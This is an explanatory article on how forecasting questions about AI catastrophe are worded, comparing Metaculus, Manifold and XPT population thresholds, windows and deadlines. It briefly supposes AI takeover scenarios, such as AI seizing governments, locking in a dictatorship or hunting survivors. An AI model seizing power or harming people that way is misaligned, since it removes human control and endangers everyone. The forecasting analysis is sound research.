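# Population thresholds and resolution criteria in forecasting questions about AI catastrophe

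## What is a resolution criterion, and why do catastrophe questions count people?

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities, and whose true answer someone later records. Forecasters use such questions for elections, rocket launches, and global disasters, including ones that advanced AI might cause. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. The best-known criteria for AI catastrophe count people. These resolve to yes if a stated share of humanity dies within a few years, or if fewer than a stated number of humans remain.

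Suppose one forecaster expects AI systems to take control of the world's governments and economies around 2060 and leave nearly everyone alive, while another expects that AI will never take over. If a platform asks them whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, both can answer "no" with the same confidence, and the average of their forecasts won't show that they disagree about a takeover. Question writers accept this limitation because of what a forecasting question needs in order to work.

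### The parts of a forecasting question

A working question has an event, a deadline, criteria, someone with the authority to resolve it, and usually a score.

A question's deadline is easier to specify than the rest of its wording. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, wants absolute dates, because someone who reads "in the next 100 years" a decade later may not know when the hundred years began. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100. The bet specified a date and a price, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting*, they ended up with an arbiter because nobody had settled what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant.

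Resolution criteria settle in advance what an arbiter would otherwise have to decide. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and plan for the case where that source stops publishing. Only the site's administrators may resolve a question, and they turn down most proposals that would take them more than about 15 minutes of work, unless they judge the question important enough.

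The score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts from the logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster who gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred receives ln *p*. This is 0 for certainty and falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. Metaculus rescales it into a Baseline score, which for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores +100.

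Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. If she enters 80%, she scores +68 if it happens and −132 if it does not, so her expected score is +28. If she exaggerates and enters 90%, the scores become +85 and −232, and her expected score drops to +21. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when, as here, honesty gives the best expected score. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst possible Baseline score to −897. It also means that a forecaster who thinks the chance of human extinction is one in ten thousand cannot enter that number.

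### Metaculus, Manifold and the XPT

Metaculus is a prediction poll, meaning that each forecaster enters a probability and the site combines them into a community forecast. Until late 2023, the main reward was a running total of "Metaculus points". Since then, the site has relied on the Baseline score and on a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Some of its tournaments pay cash prizes.

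On Manifold, a prediction market, users buy and sell shares in "yes" and "no" with a play currency called mana, and the price of a share reflects the current probability. Someone who thinks a price of 20% is too low buys "yes" and pushes it up. According to the EA Forum's *Manifold Markets* entry, any user can create a question, and users can turn their mana into charitable donations. A market's creator normally also resolves it and may use personal judgement, so Manifold can host questions that Metaculus would reject.

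The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The tournament was closed to the public. FRI recruited more than 100 people, some of them specialists in particular dangers and others superforecasters, people with a strong measured record on short-range questions. Both groups answered the same questions and debated their reasons. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director explains that the tournament covered the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years separately from extinction.

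For questions about existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, preferred polls to markets. They argued that polls tend to be more accurate on questions that stay open for months or years, allow more flexible scoring, and better identify skilled forecasters. The evidence they cite comes from questions that resolve much sooner than the decades-long ones discussed here, so it supports their preference only loosely.

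The platforms also differ in how much vagueness they allow. One commenter on the LessWrong post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agreed that the average Manifold market is far too ambiguous, but added that many people would never write a question if they had to meet Metaculus's standard. Precise criteria can still miss what the writer meant. The same commenter said that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against the answer most people would give, because of a technicality.

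### The clairvoyance test

Question writers have a standard check for vagueness, which comes from decision analysis. In 1988, Ronald Howard described an imaginary clairvoyant with access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. He later described her as knowing every past and future fact but having no judgement. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what the writer meant. Metaculus includes the test in its guidelines, under the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name. One of its examples of a failing question is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant could read all of the system's code and output and would still have to ask what counts as a goal.

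Even someone who knew everything that would happen this century might not be able to answer "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?", because the question doesn't define its terms. They wouldn't know whether a financial crash that ruins a continent is a catastrophe, or whether the word requires a million deaths or a billion. "Cause" is also unclear. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus and a government bungled the response, they would know the whole chain of events but have no rule for deciding whether AI caused the deaths. Nor does "by 2100" settle whether a disaster that begins in 2099 and peaks in 2103 would count.

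A population version might read: "Before 1 January 2100, will the number of living humans ever be at least 10% lower than at some moment in the previous five years?" A clairvoyant could answer by counting the living on every day of the century, without any view on politics, technology or what makes life worth living. This version nearly passes the clairvoyance test, but two problems remain. It leaves out AI, and adding "because of AI" brings back the trouble with "cause". The people who resolve the question must also rely on estimates of world population, and a disaster large enough to matter might stop anyone from making them.

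Counting people also lets forecasters use the same measure for every danger. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the underlying studies dealt with human extinction, others with civilisational collapse or a lesser global catastrophe, and some did not specify severity, so their estimates can't be used to rank AI against pandemics. A fixed death toll, as in the XPT, at least lets forecasters put nuclear war, disease and AI on one scale.

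### What a headcount stands in for

Many people who worry about AI are concerned about more than deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely cited 2013 definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and also the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In the podcast interview, Karger calls the XPT's two outcomes types of existential catastrophe, but on Ord's definition the death of a tenth of humanity would not qualify by itself, since the survivors might recover completely.

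In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why existential catastrophe can't simply be defined as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction could count. Even then, the end of *Homo sapiens* might be no great loss if successors with comparable intelligence and sentience took over. Greaves allows that even replacement by AI without feelings might not be an existential catastrophe, if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

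People could survive other kinds of catastrophe. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, a climate that permanently supports far fewer people, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world forever. A question about a 10% fall in population would count the war but not a regime that took power without mass killing.

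A question about potential itself would be hard to write because "potential" is hard to define. One definition is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects it with the example of a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential has not fallen, yet most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Another definition is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. But assuming that humanity acts well rules out the scenarios that cause the concern, such as a permanent dictatorship.

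She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average worth of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In its simplest form, the definition makes an event *C* an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. In words, learning that *C* happens must lower the expected value of the future by a large part of what extinction would cost. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable. She goes on to replace "learning that *C* happens" with a more causal notion, so that the mere discovery of a catastrophe does not count as a second one.

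The clairvoyant cannot apply this formula. She can see whether the dictatorship ever falls, but V depends on how much a future is worth, which in turn depends on disputed questions, such as whether it is bad if people who could have existed never do. Some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would be bad at all, and if they are right, the formula has no standard of comparison. Choosing α also requires judgement.

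A human resolver in 2100 would also have trouble judging whether a catastrophe was permanent, because people living under it may be unable to tell. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI makes a dictatorship impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a revolution that will never come, so a resolver among them would have no grounds for answering yes.

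Greaves also describes what question writers do in practice, though she is not writing about forecasting. They replace a concept that involves values with a plain description that they believe picks out the cases that matter. The description is usually narrower than the concept, and it reflects the beliefs of whoever chose it. A population threshold reflects the belief that an AI catastrophe worth asking about would kill a great many people. The first of the two forecasters at the start does not share that belief, but she cannot show this in her answer to the question.

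### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Karger and colleagues call this general problem the rigour-relevance trade-off. Questions with quick, objective answers are often of doubtful importance, while the questions policymakers most need answered may take decades to resolve. They recommend a mix of both kinds, so that the weaknesses offset one another.

A question about the world's population in 2100 has criteria that are about as firm as criteria get, because counting people removes disputes about what the question means. But no forecaster alive today can expect feedback on it in time to learn anything. Its relevance is high for someone who fears an engineered plague, but low for someone who fears losing control of AI without mass deaths.

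To deal with the wait, Karger and colleagues propose two measures. Forecasters would forecast clusters of early-warning signs that resolve within a year or so, each with a plausible link to the distant outcome. They would also predict the median forecast of another team of skilled forecasters, which can be checked within days. Karger and colleagues call this second measure reciprocal scoring, and they acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

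They illustrate the first idea with a branching diagram about AI. It starts with whether AI systems will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, then moves on to whether world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045. Anyone with the test results and the growth statistics could resolve both questions. The diagram ends with "AI causes existential catastrophe by 2070" but gives no criteria for resolving it.

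## What do the main forecasting questions say, word for word?

To make "catastrophe" resolvable, a question writer has to pick a number of people, a period in which the loss must happen, and a deadline. Writers on Metaculus, in the XPT and on Manifold made different choices, so the same disaster can resolve one question to yes and an almost identical one to no, sometimes because of a single word.

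### Extinction on Metaculus

On 12 November 2017, a Metaculus user called jzima opened *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which closes on 2 January 2100. Its threshold is zero, so even two survivors would be enough for a "no". Extinction from any cause counts, so a forecaster who expects no trouble from AI might still give a high probability because of nuclear war. In the background text, jzima cites a 2008 poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put extinction by 2100 at 19%, but warns that most people who attend such conferences already think extinction likely.

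About 1,800 people have forecast on this question, more than four times as many as on any other Metaculus question described here. An earlier version of the title had "by 2100", which left it unclear whether a disaster during 2100 would count. The title now has "before" instead of "by", so a disaster during that year would not count.

Metaculus also asks forecasters to assume that an AI catastrophe causes human extinction before 2300 and to predict when "the last human" will die.

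### A tenth of humanity within five years

On 11 October 2018, the Metaculus user Tamay opened *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), whose full title allows the fall to happen in "any period of 5 years". The question closes on 1 January 2100 and is scheduled to resolve the next day. It is the starting point of the Ragnarök series. Tamay posted an overview of the series, *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), four days later.

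The word "decrease" makes this a question about net population. A resolver checks whether the number of people alive is at least 10% lower than it was five years earlier. Births offset some of the deaths, and the resolver doesn't need to determine how anyone died.

The phrase "any period" lets the five years begin on any day. Suppose the world loses 6% of its people in 2049 and 5% of the remainder in 2051, and its population is otherwise steady. Comparing only the populations at the start of 2045, 2050 and 2055 would show two falls of less than 10%. But a five-year period beginning in January 2049 includes both losses, which together reduce the population by 10.7% (0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893), so the question resolves to yes.

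The series isn't entirely consistent about the length of the period. A companion question, on when an AI catastrophe will happen if there is one this century, allows a period of "5 years or less". Suppose a population grows by 1% a year, except for one year in which it shrinks by 12%. That single year is enough under "5 years or less". But any period of exactly five years that includes it also includes four years of growth, and 0.88 × 1.01⁴ is about 0.916, a fall of only 8.4%. Tamay's question would then resolve "no" if its title were read literally. Few administrators would insist on that reading, and most forecasters probably don't have it in mind, but even a clairvoyant would have to ask which reading the writer meant.

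The companion question also defines a catastrophe as one that "claims at least 10% of the human population", which is a count of deaths. Suppose the world had 1,000 people, and over five years an AI-caused disaster killed 110 of them while births exceeded all other deaths by 50. The disaster would have claimed 11% of the population, but the population would have fallen by only 6%, to 940. This would be an AI catastrophe under the companion question but not under the question that starts the series, which measures the net fall. The difference matters for events close to the threshold but hardly matters for very large disasters, and it would shrink if births collapsed during the disaster, as they might.

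### From any catastrophe to near extinction

Tamay's 10% question covers all causes. The series covers AI specifically in a chain of conditional questions, each of which assumes a "yes" to the previous one.

The forecaster first estimates the chance of a 10% fall in the human population by 2100, whatever the reason. The next question's title begins "If a global catastrophe occurs", and the forecaster estimates the chance that it will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The last question is the 95% question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), which opened on 13 January 2019 and closes on 31 December 2099. The forecaster assumes an AI catastrophe has happened and estimates the chance that it will "reduce the human population by 95% or more". The series has parallel 95% questions for a climate disaster and for "other risk".

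Write C for a catastrophe, A for "AI caused it" and N for near extinction. The probability of near extinction through AI is then

P(C, A and N) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(N | C and A),

where the bar means "given that". Take a forecaster who answers 20%, 25% and 40%. Multiplying the first two gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying by the third gives a 2% chance of near extinction through AI.

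Splitting the estimate lets forecasters express probabilities below Metaculus's floor of 0.1%, since answers of 5%, 10% and 10% multiply to 0.05%. It also lets a forecaster who knows a lot about pandemics but nothing about AI answer only the first question.

That freedom makes the product harder to interpret when it uses community forecasts instead of one person's. About 400 forecasters have answered the 10% question, about 430 the question about AI as the cause, and about 240 the 95% question. If the people who answer the 95% question are unusually worried about AI, the product combines their view of severity with a different group's view of the cause.

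The titles are also ambiguous if the century has more than one catastrophe. Suppose a natural plague kills a fifth of humanity in 2040 and an AI disaster does the same in 2080. "If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to" AI then has no obvious answer, because "it" could be either event. The companion question on timing avoids this problem because it resolves on the first day a catastrophe caused by AI has occurred, regardless of any earlier ones with other causes. A forecaster who expects several disasters could therefore assign a higher probability to at least one AI catastrophe than the first two links imply.

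If no catastrophe occurs, the later questions in the chain have no outcome to resolve on. Under its criteria, the timing question then resolves as "ambiguous", with neither a date nor a yes or no.

The series defines near extinction as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years that reaches at least 95% within 25 years. The 25-year limit leaves time for the aftermath of a disaster, such as famine or the loss of modern medicine, to reduce the population further, but it excludes a slow decline over a century or more.

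Arithmetically, the 10% part is redundant, because a population can't fall by 95% in 25 years without losing at least 10% in some five-year period. If it shrank by just under 10% every five years, it would still have 59% of its people after 25 years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and would take about 140 years to lose 95%. The 10% part does give a resolver a particular event from which to trace the later deaths, and whose cause has already been settled in the chain.

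Under the 25-year window, a catastrophe in December 2099 would have until December 2124 to become a near extinction. The "other risk" version, added to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021) on 29 December 2021, allows for this by closing on 31 December 2099 and scheduling resolution for 31 December 2124. The AI version closes on the same day but is scheduled to resolve on 15 June 2101. If administrators kept to that date, and an AI catastrophe in 2095 had killed 60% of humanity by then and was on its way to 95%, the question would resolve to "no". They could presumably wait, since a scheduled date is only a plan.

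In another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the chance that humanity dies out within two decades of the population falling below 400 million, if that happens before 2100. Four hundred million is 5% of 8 billion, roughly the threshold for near extinction at the end of the chain. The question isn't specific to AI, so multiplying the chain by its forecast would assume that survivors of an AI catastrophe are as likely to die out as survivors of a nuclear war. Anyone who expects a hostile AI to keep hunting survivors would reject that assumption.

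### The XPT's two outcomes

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts). FRI asked them for the probability of catastrophe and of extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Rose Hadshar's write-up of the tournament's AI results, produced with FRI, quotes the extinction question. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date. The first half is redundant, because a population of zero is also below 5,000, but it makes clear that the threshold is meant to represent extinction. The question therefore counts as extinction a world in which a few thousand people survive and their descendants might one day repopulate the planet. A fall from 8 billion people to 5,000 is a loss of 99.99994%. Metaculus's 95% criterion allows up to 400 million survivors, 80,000 times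 as many.

Hadshar summarizes the criterion for catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis of whether faster research is worth its dangers, reproduces the tournament's questions about pathogens, which show how FRI phrased such a criterion in full. A genetically engineered pathogen must kill more than 1% of humans within five years, as a percentage of those "alive at the beginning of the period".

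Combining the AI and 10% conditions gives a criterion that differs from Tamay's in several ways. The denominator is the population on the first day, so deaths of children born during the five years don't count. Ordinary deaths from age or heart disease don't count either, since AI has to be the cause. Births don't offset deaths, so if the disaster kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start, the answer is yes even if the population has grown by the end. In the town of 1,000, the answer would be yes if at least 101 of the 110 dead had been alive at the start. Hadshar nevertheless lists the XPT's figure beside a Metaculus forecast of an AI catastrophe that reduces the population by more than 10%, noting that definitions and dates may differ. The two forecasts are similar, but the deaths version is usually easier to satisfy.

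The pathogen questions also run until "the end of" each year. If the AI questions share that deadline, a disaster in the summer of 2100 would fall before the XPT's deadline but several months after Metaculus's.

In the main tournament, the threshold was 1% for pathogens and 10% for AI. FRI moved the 10% questions about pathogens into a single survey after the tournament because its funders worried about information hazards, the risk that a discussion spreads knowledge someone could use to do harm. Ranking AI against engineered disease at the 10% threshold therefore means comparing forecasts that came out of months of team debate with answers to a one-off survey, so the two are a little less comparable than the shared threshold suggests.

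Each XPT deadline includes the ones before it, so a forecaster's probability can only stay level or rise from 2030 to 2050 to 2100, and readers can work out the risk between deadlines. Superforecasters' median for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humans was 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. If *r* is a constant yearly risk over those twenty years, then (1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.985 / 0.9975, which makes *r* about 0.06%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the same figure in estimating how fast biological danger might grow. Metaculus's questions have only one date, around the end of the century, so they give no such breakdown, although the companion question on timing gives similar information for AI.

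The survey after the tournament also had a looser question. FRI told respondents to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, had arrived by 2070, and asked for the probability of "human extinction" by 2100 and by 2200. Hadshar notes that the survey gave no further details on extinction, so one respondent might have kept the tournament's threshold of 5,000 in mind while another might have meant the death of the last human. The quoted wording also doesn't mention AI as the cause, so extinction by an asteroid in 2090 would fit it, even though the write-up treats the answers as forecasts of AI risk. Probably few respondents gave asteroids much weight, but any comparison between these answers and the tournament's has to allow for both changes in wording.

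Specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about long-run threats from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. Because the question set a population threshold, the two groups can't have been arguing about whether a ruined civilisation of ten million people counts as extinct, though they may still have understood "cause" differently.

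### The 5,000 criterion after the XPT

FRI used the 5,000 criterion again in its next project on AI, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The project began with interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability for AI-related extinction by 2100, the study's "ultimate question", and then proposed earlier events that would raise or lower that probability, such as a failure to control an AI system by some date. FRI's staff wrote 75 forecasting questions from these suggestions.

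The study shortens its ultimate question to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A footnote gives the working definition: AI must be a proximate cause of a drop in world population to under 5,000 "at any time before 2100". Another footnote credits this definition to the XPT and cites page 134 of the tournament's report, which defines extinction as a "reduction of the global population to less than 5000". Because of the words "at any time", such a drop would count even if the population recovered to 50,000 before the deadline. "Before 2100" also sets the deadline a year earlier than "by the end of 2100" would.

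It is less clear that interviewees had the 5,000 in mind. The conversations lasted about an hour, and the interviewers spent up to ten minutes explaining the project's aims and method. Most participants had already thought a great deal about AI-related extinction, some of them in the XPT, and many hesitated to give a precise figure. Someone with a long-held "probability of doom" might well have given that number, regardless of which outcomes it covered.

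The wording of the ultimate question also affects which of the 75 questions look valuable. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues combined these estimates into a "value of information", which is how much learning the answer to a question would be expected to shift a forecaster's view of the ultimate outcome. A question about AI systems taking power from people therefore scored well only to the extent that forecasters thought the event would make a population below 5,000 more or less likely.

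The question writers could adjust the thresholds for the 75 earlier events. Following their template, they considered false positives and false negatives, and they could change a threshold that made a "yes" or a "no" nearly certain, because a question whose answer everyone expects has little value of information. They left the threshold for the ultimate question at 5,000, which kept it comparable with the XPT.

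The researchers then posted several of the study's most informative questions to two forecasting platforms. The ultimate question reached Metaculus on 11 August 2024, a day before the date on the working paper. The user lbiii (2024) titled it *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, dropping the word "extinction". The question belongs to the Metaculus group "Conditional Trees: AI Risk", closes on 1 January 2100 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 July 2100. It has drawn 76 forecasters.

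A related Metaculus question uses a much smaller death toll. Its condition is that AI "kills more than 1 million people" before 2050, and forecasters estimate whether the policy response will then be insufficient. This closely resembles the study's most informative question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response. A million is about 0.0125% of humanity, one eight-hundredth of the 10% criterion. The title doesn't specify how quickly the deaths must occur, so smaller accidents over twenty years could add up to a million. The community's forecast is conditional on the death toll, so it doesn't show how likely that toll is.

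### Looser wording on Manifold

One user-written extinction market on Manifold resolves to no if "at least one human is alive on Jan 1, 2030". Its title and criteria set no minimum share of the population that must die and no five-year window, and any cause counts. The test applies on a single day, but in practice this is the same as extinction, because a species with no living members cannot recover.

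The market's writer took the definition of "human" from a Metaculus question. It covers biological creatures who descend from people living around the year 2000 "via a chain of live births from mothers", or who could have children with such people. It excludes AIs and "ems", which are computer emulations of human brains. One user concluded in the comments that if everyone had moved their mind into a computer by 2030, humanity would count as extinct and the market would resolve to yes.

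The Manifold market's definition, borrowed from Metaculus, counts survivors only if they are "known to the entities operating Metaculus". That is an ordinary way to handle missing evidence on Metaculus, but on Manifold it makes the outcome depend on what another website's staff know. The definition also counts humans anywhere in the observable universe "(or multiverse)", and traders discussed in several comments whether other universes could keep the market at "no" for ever.

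Another Manifold market is about whether AI will "wipe out humanity", an everyday phrase with no threshold. If a few hundred people survived in Antarctica, some readers would say humanity had been wiped out and others would not. A commenter noticed that traders rated extinction from any cause as less likely than AI wiping out humanity, though AI is only one possible cause. The commenter attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario more probable than the general outcome that includes it. The difference in wording could also explain it, if some traders would count humanity as wiped out despite survivors.

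### Which answers follow from which

The answers to some of these questions limit the answers to others. If nobody is alive in 2100, the population must have dropped below 5,000 at some point. So a forecaster's probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability of a fall below 5,000, if both cover every cause and have the same deadline. A drop from 8 billion people to 5,000 by 2100 also requires a fall of at least 10% within some five-year period, because fifteen successive five-year falls of just under 10% would still leave more than 1.6 billion people.

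These limits don't apply when only one of the questions involves AI. If AI leaves 3,000 people alive in 2090 and they survive the decade, lbiii's question resolves to yes and jzima's to no. If an asteroid kills everyone, the answers are reversed. A forecaster can consistently give either question the higher probability, so a gap between the two community forecasts doesn't by itself show that either crowd has made a mistake.

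The population criteria compare as follows. "Net population" means that a resolver compares headcounts, and "deaths" that a resolver adds up people killed.

| Platform or study | Outcome | Threshold | Time window | Net population or deaths | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (2017) | Extinction, any cause | No humans left | None | Net population | Before 2100 |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök series (2018) | Catastrophe, any cause | Fall of at least 10% | Any period of 5 years | Net population | 1 January 2100 |
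| Metaculus, Ragnarök series | Date of an AI catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity | 5 years or less | Deaths ("claims") | Before 2100 |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök series (2019) | Near extinction, given an AI catastrophe | Fall of at least 95%, after one of at least 10% in 5 years | 25 years | Net population | Catastrophe by the end of 2099 |
| XPT (2022) | AI catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity | 5 years | Deaths | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
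| XPT (2022) | Extinction through AI | Below 5,000 people | None | Net population | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Conditional Trees (2024) | Extinction through AI | Below 5,000 people | None, at any time | Net population | Before 2100 |
| Metaculus (2024) | Fall below 5,000 through AI | Below 5,000 people | None | Net population | Before 2100 |
| Manifold | Extinction, any cause | No humans left | A single day | Net population | 1 January 2030 |

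## Why 10%, 95% and 5,000, and do these figures mark a real break?

A question writer might choose a threshold because humanity could recover from a slightly smaller loss but not from a slightly larger one, or might just pick a round number. A forecast about the population falling below 5,000 concerns humanity's entire future if recovery from that point is impossible, but a catastrophe that could be temporary if recovery is possible.

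### From ten million deaths to a tenth of humanity

Early thresholds were much lower. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection they edited, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) loosely define their subject as risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They say that an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion isn't a global catastrophe, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion is one, even if part of the world escapes. They leave the definition vague for anything in between, and say that a precise cut-off does not yet seem "needful".

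Both examples equate one death with $1 million of damage. Ten million people were about 0.15% of humanity in 2008, and the editors list many events that killed more, including the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and both world wars. Humanity has repeatedly recovered from losses of this size, so 10 million deaths can't be a point of no return.

Readers soon treated the example as a minimum. Baum (2009) wrote in a review of the book for *Risk Analysis* that the editors define global catastrophes as events that cause at least about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

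The 2008 Oxford conference poll, from which jzima took the 19% chance of extinction, used different numbers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants to estimate the chance that each of several dangers would kill at least 1 million people, at least 1 billion, or everyone before 2100. They don't explain why they chose these categories. A billion people were about 15% of the world's population at the time, so the middle category was already close to the 10% that question writers use now.

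The figure of a tenth appears in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) that the Global Challenges Foundation published with the Global Priorities Project. Its definition, as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". The quoted definition includes no reason for choosing a tenth.

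A HuffPost article about the report notes that the Spanish flu of 1918 killed as many as one person in twenty, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six. A 10% threshold therefore separates every disaster in living memory from the worst plagues on record, which makes it sensible for studying disasters that nobody alive has seen. But this doesn't show that the effects of a disaster change sharply at 10%, and even after the Black Death, the world's population had returned to its earlier level by about 1500.

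*Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues on the worst possible outcomes of global warming, calls the loss of 10% of humanity a global decimation and the loss of 25% a global catastrophe. Researchers had already used 25% as a minimum by 1999. "Decimation" was originally the Roman army's punishment of killing one soldier in ten, which may be as good an explanation as any for the 10% figure. A later review for the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council cites both the 2016 report and *Climate Endgame* for a range of 10% to 25%.

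Kemp and colleagues also require severe disruption of critical systems, such as the food supply, within years or decades. Unlike either percentage, this condition describes a change in how the world works. Some researchers use no number and define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of global civilisation and makes it collapse. Such an event would be a real break, but the clairvoyant would have to ask what "resilience" and "collapse" mean. When Tamay wrote the 10% criterion in 2018, he kept the headcount, added the five-year window and left out anything like "comparable impact". This gave him a question that people could resolve, but it removed the part of the definition that explained why a tenth might matter.

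### The smallest group that can last

FRI's definition of extinction gives no reason for 5,000 either, but biology suggests one. In conservation biology, a species' minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist, where "likely" might mean, for example, a 99% chance of lasting forty generations. Small groups face dangers that matter little to large ones. Relatives have children together more often, so more children inherit two copies of gene variants that are harmful only in pairs. Useful variants disappear when the few people who carry them happen to have no children. One failed harvest, or a decade in which most babies are boys, can wipe out the group.

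In a 2007 meta-analysis, the ecologists Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook gathered published estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species. The median was 4,169 individuals, which rounds up to 5,000. The wording of FRI's question doesn't make this connection, though, and the match could be a coincidence.

Even if FRI did have the meta-analysis in mind, a median across species is a poor guide to humans, because many species need far more individuals than the median and many need far fewer. The estimates also apply to a single population whose members can breed with one another, while the XPT's 5,000 is a total for the whole planet. The criterion therefore treats 5,000 people in one valley, who could marry, trade and share seed with one another, the same as a hundred groups of fifty on different continents, which could not.

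The genetic danger also increases gradually as a group gets smaller, with no sudden change at 5,000 or any other size. In a standard model from population genetics, a group with an effective size of Nₑ, roughly the number of people who breed, loses a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic variation in each generation. After *t* generations it has kept (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ of what it had. If a group's effective size is a third of its total size, and the group stays the same size for forty generations, or about a thousand years, a group of 5,000 would lose about 1% of its variation, a group of 500 about 11%, and a group of 50 about 70%.

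Humans also differ from wild animals in ways that could help or hurt a small group's chances of survival. They can avoid marrying cousins, store food, and write down what they know. If the survivors kept enough technology, they might even repair harmful genes. But humans reproduce slowly, and most people alive today have never grown their own food.

### What past bottlenecks can tell us

If humanity has been through a very small population before, that would be evidence about how few people it needs to survive. Scientists once thought the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped humans out, but more recent evidence suggests that this is unlikely, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone.

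In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues inferred from the genomes of 3,154 living people that our ancestors' population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. If a third of the population was breeding, the total was a little under 4,000, which is below the 5,000 threshold in the XPT's definition of extinction.

However, Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found the evidence for such a severe bottleneck insufficient, and Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argued that the apparent bottleneck is probably a statistical artefact. Even if Hu and colleagues are right, their result would show only that a population of this size can survive, not that one usually does, because geneticists can sample only the descendants of groups that survived. Those ancestors also already knew how to live without farms or factories.

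The 5,000 figure works better as a stand-in for zero survivors than as a biological threshold, since neither genetics nor conservation biology shows that humanity is doomed below it or safe above it. A disaster that kills all but a few thousand people is unlikely to stop there, so the chance of falling below 5,000 should be close to the chance of extinction. With this threshold, the resolver also doesn't have to establish whether someone is still alive on a remote island.

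The exceptions are mostly deliberate. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If it had somehow succeeded using AI, whether the XPT counted the result as extinction would depend on whether the cult had 4,000 members or 6,000, though the two outcomes would be almost the same.

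### Would the survivors of a 95% loss die out?

A 95% loss would leave about 400 million survivors, roughly the world's population in the fourteenth century. About 99.999% of those survivors would also have to die for the population to fall to 5,000. Counted in tenfold reductions, the fall from 8 billion to 400 million is only about a fifth of the way to 5,000.

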